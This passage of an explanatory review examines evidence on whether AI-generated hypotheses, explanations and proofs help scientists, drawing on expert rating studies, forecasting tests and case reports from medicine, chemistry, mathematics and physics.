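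Turner wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, and an agent is well suited to working that out. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, fewer than the average of 53 estimates that Claude Code produced per run in the immigration study. If the service passes the board's test in 15 of the 16, the choices hardly matter. If it passes only when the analyst measures yield per hectare, the recommendation depends on that decision. The analyst can find out whether a choice makes any difference before having to judge which argument sounds better. Researchers seem willing to use agents for such work. In Anthropic's randomised study of access to Claude Code, 39 per cent of those who received it used AI to check how robust their results were, compared with 28 per cent of the control group.

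Before seeing the 16 results, the analyst should decide what pattern would justify extending the service. Otherwise the results could be used to support any of several conclusions, and the verdicts in the immigration study show how easily an agent can pick one. Herdağdelen and colleagues also recommend that organisations settle in advance which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them, because a signature on a report is no longer good evidence that the signer made those decisions independently.

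## Scientists' ratings of machine hypotheses, and tests of whether explanations predict results

Scientists have to decide whether to work on a new hypothesis long before they know whether it is true, so researchers who evaluate hypotheses made by AI models usually ask experts to rate them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest survey of this kind, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They asked scientists about hypotheses that language models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own papers.

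They started from 121,640 preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal. Most were in biology or medicine, and the rest in the social sciences or chemistry. From each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, some background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. A filter removed cases in which the puzzle or background revealed those hypotheses. Then 26 language models received the puzzle and background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

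Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible from one another. The author rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how easily an experiment could test it) and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they would be to pursue it in a new paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

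The ratings were near the middle of the scales in all four fields. The midpoint of the probability scale means a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Ratings were lowest in the social sciences, though the differences between fields were small.

Probability mattered most when scientists rated their willingness to pursue each of their five hypotheses. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. On these figures, a hypothesis rated 8 for probability and 3 for novelty would score about 0.64 points higher on willingness than an equally feasible one rated 4 for probability and 8 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated those hypotheses more probable and feasible but less novel.

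Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Some preference for probable ideas is sensible, because work on a false hypothesis is often wasted. But an idea across a cognitive valley is likely to look both improbable and unfamiliar, so scientists who choose this way will rarely pick one.

The figures also suggest that an explanation would influence scientists most by making a hypothesis seem more probable. The survey did not test this. The models were told to be concise and leave out background, so scientists saw short hypotheses with little supporting argument.

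The ratings also cannot show how the models compare with people, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew this. The survey's introduction warned them that some might be intentionally weak. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. But the most-cited scientists were only about 0.16 points less willing than the least-cited.

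### Models seldom propose that an effect is absent

One of the survey's example puzzles is how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The authors expected that changing the feeds for six months would make no difference, because hostility between parties rests on stable identities. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed that more content from the other side would reduce hostility. Another OpenAI model, o3, proposed that such content would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones.

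The authors' prediction is a null hypothesis: it predicts no effect. Bao and colleagues counted only null hypotheses that researchers expected to be true, not those that statisticians routinely write down and hope to reject. Authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8 per cent of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4 per cent. When the authors had proposed one, there was a 90.6 per cent chance that none of the models had.

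Neither giving the models a paper's full introduction nor letting them search the web closed the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn the habit from the scientific literature, because journals publish positive findings more readily. Training models to follow instructions may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Two small models proposed far fewer null hypotheses after such training, while a third proposed slightly more.

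The gap affects only a few papers in every thousand. But a well-founded prediction of no effect can save scientists years of work on an idea that leads nowhere, so scientists who take their ideas from models would lose out if they saw fewer such predictions. The share of medical and social-science papers whose abstracts report the absence of an effect had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests a wider change. This does not show that AI caused the fall, since other research habits may have changed at the same time.

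The survey's results on variety are more encouraging. Hypotheses from reasoning models were about as diverse as the authors' own, although those from other models were more alike. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so this does not contradict the finding by Artiles and colleagues that Claude repeated ideas when they asked it for 300.

### How steady a scientist's rating is

A rating is of little use if the same scientist would give a very different one a few weeks later. To test whether ratings change, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked each of 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers rated another selection of six AI ideas and the same published idea. Nobody had told them that an idea would be repeated.

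The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the evidence that standards drifted in one direction is weak. There is better evidence that individual ratings are unsteady. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The relative importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

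Unsteady ratings are a problem for any study in which people rate an idea, see an explanation and then rate the idea again. With errors as large as those at Duke, the average rating from five people would change by more than a point about a third of the time, even if nobody's opinion had changed. Such a study needs many raters, and some of them should rate the idea twice without seeing an explanation.

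Zhang and colleagues also show how a change in ratings can be mistaken for an improvement in a model. They adjusted an automated evaluator to match the researchers' first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. But the idea that each researcher rated in both rounds gained 0.44 points without changing, so the new selection may have been no better. This comparison is also uncertain, because it relies on only one repeated idea per researcher.

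Scientists also disagree with one another. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Ratings before and after the work

Experts could all give an idea the same rating and still be wrong about how it would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas about new ways to prompt language models. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topics, without learning its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had written the other 24.

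The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and then wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Experts had already scored the ideas from 1 to 10. Reviewers who did not know the source of each idea then scored the papers.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
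| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the work began, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' higher initial scores were misleading, but not that the human ideas were better.

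Many of the first reviewers judged the ideas assuming that the experiments would succeed. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict", but that successful experiments would make it a solid paper. Once the experiments were done, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

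Some AI proposals appealed to reviewers because they included work that was impractical. In one, native speakers of several languages were to judge a model's output, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who executed it used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

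The early scores barely predicted the later ones. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, and inconsistent ratings would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers had some insight. Still, the results don't suggest that experts could tell which ideas would work.

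The first reviewers read written proposals, but the study did not vary how well each proposal argued for its idea, so it can't show whether the AI's arguments caused the high early scores. Evidence from working laboratories would help, but MIT has disavowed the best-known such study, a 2024 paper reporting that an AI tool greatly increased discoveries in a materials laboratory.

### Two small expert evaluations

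Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report that experts set 11 research goals in biomedicine and ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4.

Co-Scientist received the best average rank, 2.36, but ranking the four at random would give an average of 2.5. With 11 goals, the difference could easily be due to chance. Co-Scientist also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). The experts did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison.

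In another test, Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with the best guesses of seven experts for 15 research goals. Co-Scientist's hypotheses ranked higher, but the ranking came from an automated tournament. The survey by Bao and colleagues gives reason to doubt automated judging. They had language models rate the novelty of AI hypotheses and of the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The models' ratings of AI hypotheses also correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, at most 0.35. Laboratory experiments have supported some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which is better evidence than its tournament scores.

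XpertAI, a system for chemistry, explains how a molecule's structure affects its properties. It uses feature attributions to find the parts of the structure that matter to a model's predictions, and a language model then writes the explanation, drawing on published papers. Five chemists scored the results, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences in quality. A high score would show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful or would help a chemist predict how the next compound behaves.

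### What an explanation adds to a forecast

*Predictive Credit* measures whether an explanation helps a forecaster predict the result of an experiment. The experiments are planned changes to machine-learning programs. For example, a program that predicts how molecules will behave in toxicity tests might receive a more detailed description of each molecule. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers describe the program, its current performance and the planned change.
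2. An AI agent explains what the change should do, before the result is available.
3. A forecaster predicts the result under three conditions: with only the description, with the description and its matched explanation, and with the description and a swapped explanation written for another case. The forecaster makes two separate predictions under each condition.
4. The researchers reveal the result and calculate how far each prediction was from it.

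If $R_D$, $R_M$ and $R_S$ are the average errors with the description alone, the matched explanation and the swapped explanation, the two gains are

$$R_D - R_M \quad \text{and} \quad R_S - R_M.$$

In an invented example, a change raises a program's accuracy by 2.0 points. The forecaster predicts a rise of 0.5 points from the description alone, 1.6 with the matched explanation and 1.4 with the swapped one, so the errors are 1.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The error with the matched explanation is 1.1 points smaller than with the description alone, but only 0.2 smaller than with the swapped explanation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from something an explanation of a different case also provides, such as a reminder that changes of this kind usually help.

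Across 336 cases in three settings, the study did not confirm that the agents' explanations improved the forecasts. All the forecasters were language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the results do not show how people would respond to the explanations. The table gives the average errors for the 72 toxicity cases, where the forecasters predicted the change in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

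| Forecaster | Description only | Matched explanation | Swapped explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0182 | 0.0202 | 0.0201 |

The explanations made the forecasts more consistent. For V4 Pro, the gap between the two predictions for the same case shrank by 64.5 per cent with matched explanations and 59.1 per cent with swapped ones. A scientist who asked a model the same question twice might take this agreement as a sign that the answer was right, even though the average error hardly changed.

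Each swapped explanation in the toxicity cases came from a case with the same toxicity test and planned change, differing only in a random part of the set-up. A good explanation of one case would often suit the other, which made this a demanding comparison. But the similarity between cases can't explain why the matched explanations did not clearly improve on the description alone.

In another setting, with 120 simulated cases, the swapped explanation concerned a different change. Matched explanations did better than swapped ones on one measure of error, but their gain over the description alone was not significant. The agents had chosen these changes themselves, and 109 of the 111 explanations that predicted whether performance would improve or worsen predicted an improvement. Of the 111 predictions, 65 were right, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 64 times.

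The remaining 144 cases were a weak test at first because the forecaster received many of the explanations on structured cards, more than half of which were empty. In a follow-up, the forecaster received the full text of every explanation, but there was still no detectable gain in accuracy.

The forecaster could use an explanation that contained new information. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. The planned change would help a program fit curved patterns, so it was useful only if the data contained such a pattern. A true explanation revealed whether the data contained one and reduced the average error from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8, while a false explanation raised it to 8.2.

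This fits the proof by Guo and colleagues. The agents wrote their explanations from information the forecaster already had, whereas the researchers' true explanations added a fact missing from the description. But because the false explanations did harm, a scientist would also need a way to check such a fact.

### What scientists want to check themselves

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Several said they check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about small errors in confident answers, and about tools that find only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

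Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it opened. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the explanation indicates that a missing study exists, so finding it takes a separate search. Ai2 proposes testing agents in advance for whether they overlook contradictory evidence. Scientists would then know how often to expect omissions, though not whether an agent had found everything in a particular case.

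The interviews show what these 17 people want, but did not test whether the checks would improve their judgement. Some also wanted to protect their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach, and another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it.

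## Case reports of scientists who learned from a model's output

Most experiments on explanations use cases that the researchers chose, whereas the scientists in case reports were working on their own problems. The strongest reports end in something that others can test without the model, such as a chemical compound or a theorem.

### Hypotheses drawn from predictive models

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what influences how judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot. The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Neither race nor the facial features that psychologists had already studied could explain this.

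The prediction showed that something in the face mattered, but it didn't identify the feature, and a heatmap would have shown only its location. To identify it, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces and altered them gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these images and asked what differed. People noticed that one face looked better groomed. In a second round, which looked for differences other than grooming, people noticed that one face was fuller and heavier.

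To test these ideas, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate real mug shots for both qualities and compared the ratings with the judges' decisions. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces, a pattern even experts had not known about. This is still an association, since a defendant who looks unkempt may also be homeless or unwell, and the judge may be reacting to that. But researchers can now study grooming without the network.

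*Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Wong et al., 2024) used explanations to look for a new family of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells, trained networks on the results, and used them to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising compounds, a search program removed atoms and bonds to find a smaller piece of the molecule that the networks still predicted would be active.

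Each piece suggested the hypothesis that other molecules containing it would also kill the bacteria. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the families these pieces had suggested. One family worked against strains that resist common antibiotics and reduced infections in mice. This result doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful, because the experiments tested the compounds directly. The family is still far from being a medicine, but chemists now have a structure they can vary, which is more useful to them than a single compound with a high score.

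In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease that they had found by analysing the inside of a model called Pleiades. The model had learned to recognise the disease from DNA fragments in the blood, and the researchers found that fragment length was one of the main features it relied on. Other scientists had used fragment lengths to detect cancer, but not Alzheimer's. A much simpler classifier based on fragment length also worked on a separate group of patients.

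This hypothesis is promising but needs further testing. The way a laboratory collects and stores blood can also affect fragment lengths, so sample handling could partly explain a difference between patients and healthy people. Testing in a separate group makes this less likely, but a study that handled every sample the same way would be better evidence.

### When the cue was irrelevant

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays, and the networks seemed extremely accurate. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and found that the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

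Heatmaps showed that one reason was that the networks often relied on the edges of the image, including the letters that radiographers add to mark the left or right side of the body. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source. DeGrave and colleagues also altered images until the predicted diagnosis changed, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had altered faces, and both the letters and the lungs changed.

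These explanations exposed the fault because a printed letter is obviously not a symptom. Other irrelevant cues are harder to recognise. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to depend on cues they had planted in the images. They tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this dependence to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted cue that the network wasn't using.

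A biologist who sees an unusual fragment length in an explanation can't tell by looking whether it comes from the disease or from storing the sample in a freezer.

### Three numbers and a theorem about knots

In mathematics, an explanation that only suggests a promising conjecture can be enough, because a proof can then establish that the conjecture is true. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the study of knots.

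In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can be bent into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using quantities that don't change when the knot is bent. One of these, the signature, is a whole number from algebra. Others, such as the volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The team suspected that the two kinds of quantity were related but did not know how.

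They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. It did far better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the geometry were related. Feature attribution then showed that the prediction depended mostly on three of the quantities, all describing the geometry close to the knot. A network given only these three did about as well.

The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error that the volume limits. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots. Then they found a way to construct knots that break it. By adding one more geometric quantity, they reached a statement they could prove:

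$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \cdot \text{vol}(K) \cdot \text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is its volume, c is a constant, and inj(K) is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part.

The network could not have supplied this theorem, and its data had supported a false version. The mathematicians learned from the attribution which three numbers to think about. They already knew from the network's predictions that there was something to find, so they might have found those numbers by training networks on different subsets of the list, but the attribution at least saved them that search.

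### A proof that people could build on

By 2026, models were producing complete proofs. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams present an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered, and describe what they did with it.

Claude's algorithm solves two famous problems faster. In 3SUM, a computer receives n numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which took about n³ steps. For decades, nobody had lowered either exponent. Researchers therefore hypothesized that nobody could, and used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. The algorithm refutes both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 in the version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams present.

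The improvement is valuable for what it taught researchers about the problems, but it has no practical use yet. With a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead outweighs this saving.

Both problems reduce to a question about multiplying two tables of numbers. The first has N rows and D columns, where D is much smaller than N, and the second has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but only N²/√D of them are wanted.

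| Method | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted entry separately | N²√D |
| Calculate the whole product with a fast method | N² |
| Claude's algorithm, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved it | N²/D^0.063 |

Fast methods repeatedly split a large multiplication into smaller ones and carry out the smallest ones directly. The new algorithm carries out only those that the wanted entries need. Each entry needs many of them, but in a method based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, every entry has one that no other entry needs and shares the rest with many other entries. Computing all the wanted entries together therefore takes less work than calculating the whole product.

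Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried something similar with better-known identities and failed. Many of their colleagues considered the underlying problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. The successful method also looks worse by a usual measure, how wide the narrow tables can be before multiplying them becomes slower. It allows a width of only N^0.12, while the best methods allow about N^0.321. This resembles a cognitive valley, because researchers who kept improving the usual measure would have moved away from the method that worked.

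An Anthropic employee had told Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and Claude, working without human input, found the algorithm instead. Anthropic gave the result to the two researchers in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified the argument, strengthened the bounds and turned the algorithm into a data structure that can look up single entries on request. That last step refuted some cases of three further conjectures. After they finished writing, an Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

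Lean can show that a theorem is true, but people have to understand its proof before they can adapt it. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) report in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* that another team, Karingula and Lovett, soon cut the core of the argument from about 18 pages to 7. Chan and colleagues then found a different algorithm for 3SUM that still calculates only the wanted entries but avoids multiplying tables. Their whole solution takes about five pages.

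The simpler version also produced a new result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to speed up the search for four or more numbers that add up to zero. Chan and colleagues sped it up for every odd count from five up, and call this "an unintended byproduct" of simplifying the method. This is good evidence that researchers learned something general from the proof, because they applied its idea to a problem that the original did not solve.

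Some of these researchers used AI in this work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with writing and checking details, and Karingula and Lovett used swarms of AI agents. Someone also posted an AI-generated solution to 3SUM, verified in Lean, that seems to use the same technique as Chan and colleagues. It had no explanation written by a person, so other researchers would have to reconstruct its ideas from the code.

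Reading a model's proof doesn't always teach the reader much. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes trying to read an AI proof that solved one of the researcher's own open problems. Reading it may have given the researcher "a bit more detailed intuition", but the researcher wasn't sure, and it took so much time that other work fell behind.

### A counterexample that needed explaining

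A polynomial map turns each point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. Mathematicians had believed for decades that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere, a claim known as the Jacobian conjecture. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable.

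It fits in three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The result doesn't determine which of the three points it came from, so the map as a whole can't be undone. A longer calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone near every point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed this with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

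Mathematicians could therefore change their minds about the conjecture without any explanation, but the formula seemed miraculous. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that a determinant of this size could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, yet all of them cancel. A polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

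Other mathematicians had worked out a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as few surprises as possible. The explanation starts with the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. Different pairs can give the same cubic. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could have come from L = t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, with Q as the product of the other two factors. This is why three points can go to the same place.

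Near any one of these choices, the ambiguity disappears. Suppose L was t − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots are now 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02. L's root must now be 1.01, because the others are too far from 1. This works as long as L and Q share no root. Tao adds a condition that guarantees this and also fixes the scale, since doubling L and halving Q would give the same cubic.

The difficult part is cutting the collection of pairs (L, Q) down to three dimensions so that polynomial formulas can turn it into ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three ways to cut it down, and one of them works. Tao can prove this by calculation but doesn't have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

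Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formula but don't explain the coefficients. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where mathematicians can't reuse the formula but might be able to reuse some of the reasoning behind it.

### Designs that took weeks to understand

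Physicists have had the same difficulty with machine-designed experiments. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs from Krenn's group that design quantum optics experiments. The programs have found arrangements of equipment that no physicist had been able to find, and laboratories have built many of them. But even when the physicists managed to understand why a design worked, it usually took them weeks.

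Around 2019, the group looked for a definition of understanding they could build into a program. The philosopher Henk de Regt had proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can recognise what a theory implies without doing the exact calculation. The group's next program, Theseus, therefore represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes whatever isn't needed to produce the result.

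One of the algorithm's designs created entanglement, a quantum link, between particles with two possible states, and produced a signal that the link had formed. The physicists immediately saw which structure in the graph made the design work, and used the same structure to design a version for particles with more states. Krenn and Champion report that the group still uses generalisations of the algorithm for most of its design tasks in quantum optics.

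This comes close to comparing obscure outputs with readable ones, because the same group studied both and was much faster with the readable ones. However, the physicists also had several more years of experience by then, and they are describing the success of their own program.

### Disagreement as a reason to look again

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2024), Mengaldo argues that an explanation is most useful to science when an expert disagrees with it. Mengaldo proposes comparing the data that a model relied on, which the paper calls the "machine view", with what experts consider important. If the two match, the experts have more reason to trust the model. If they differ, the experts may have missed something and should investigate.

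Without the explanation, an expert who agreed with a prediction would have no reason to look further, even if the model had reached it in an unexpected way. But Mengaldo sets strict conditions. The model should perform at least about as well as the best existing methods, and it should have learned causes and not just coincidences, because scientists may waste time looking for a reason behind a coincidence. The explanation also has to be accurate, come out the same when researchers repeat the analysis, and make sense to people in the field.

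An explanation can also teach experts nothing new, as an example in the version that Mengaldo posted in July 2025 shows. In the example, a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina from recent weather data relies mainly on rising temperatures over the previous two days, and less on high air pressure and moisture. Meteorologists already knew all of these signs.

A recent test in physics shows how useful disagreement can be, although it involved answers, not explanations. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Each problem had an answer that was hard to guess, usually a number, and the researchers graded AI agents by comparing the agents' answers with the experts'.

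OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers reviewed these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answers turned out to be right. With web access, it solved 49 of the 50 problems.

The experts had good reason to look again. Two people or programs are unlikely to reach the same unguessable number by accident, and if their answers differ, at least one is wrong. Which is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each is right. Suppose that experts get 90 per cent of such problems right, that their errors are unrelated to the model's, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 problems with a model as accurate as Astra, and with one that is right 54 per cent of the time, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was in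 the same test.

| | Model right 98% of the time | Model right 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, expert wrong | 98 | 54 |
| Model wrong, expert right | 18 | 414 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 46 |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is right | 83% | 11% |

An expert who disagrees with the first model should check their own work. If they did so after every disagreement with the second, they would make about four wasted checks for each error of their own that they found. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would also have been obvious to an expert. Two of them, for instance, used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem.

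Disagreement can also come from the problem or the grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited several sets of test problems and sorted the cases it examined into three groups: a faulty problem or reference solution, a grading mistake, or a real error by the model. Chandra and colleagues similarly found that they had not fully specified the conventions in two problems.

Experts who check an answer only when they disagree with the model will miss the mistakes they share with it. Shared mistakes are more likely when the model has learned from the same papers as the expert. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems even without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

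A disagreement over an explanation is harder to interpret than one over an answer. When a heatmap highlights a part of the image that a doctor considers irrelevant, the doctor may have overlooked a symptom, the network may have learned a shortcut, or the heatmap may misrepresent the network. The explanations in the COVID-19 and knot cases would have looked equally strange before the researchers did any further work. The COVID-19 network turned out to have learned a shortcut, whereas the three numbers in the knot case did matter, which mathematicians had no reason to expect.

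The work needed to verify a model's output varies greatly between fields. Astra's answers had to be recalculated, and the Jacobian formula took a few minutes of algebra to check, but Wong and colleagues had to make or buy compounds and infect mice. Checking false alarms at a rate that a mathematician could easily tolerate might use up a laboratory's whole budget.

### The failures nobody writes up

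The case reports show that scientists can learn from explanations, but not how often they do, because a laboratory that spends a month on a strange explanation and finds nothing has little to publish. If ten teams succeeded, readers would see the same ten reports whether 20 teams had tried or 500. DeGrave and colleagues could publish a failure because it affected a kind of model that hospitals might have used.

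The people who report these cases often have a stake in them too. Krenn's group built Theseus, several members of the knot team worked at DeepMind, and Goodfire sells methods for analysing models. This matters more when scientists describe how they came to an idea, because they may credit the explanation with a step they would have taken anyway. It gives no reason to doubt a theorem or a finding that a compound kills bacteria, because anyone can check those.

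It is also unknown what these scientists would have found if they had seen only the model's answer, without its explanation. In some cases the answer would probably have been enough. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so a mismatched number was enough to start the search for an error, whether or not the experts then read Astra's working. Even knowing that a problem has been solved can help, because people search differently once they know a solution exists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried to adapt other multiplication methods. If Anthropic had told them only that such an approach could beat n² steps, they might have gone back to it and found the right identity themselves.

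Researchers could now test this, because models are producing many new proofs. They could give one group of mathematicians only the statement of a theorem that a model had proved, a second group a proof verified in Lean, and a third a proof with a written account of its main idea. After a month, each group would try to extend the result to a related problem. The mathematicians would have to be new to the result, and the researchers would have to publish the outcome even if the written account made no difference. Case reports can't replace such a test, but they suggest what it should measure. Chan and colleagues showed they had learned from the 3SUM proof by solving a problem its authors had left open.
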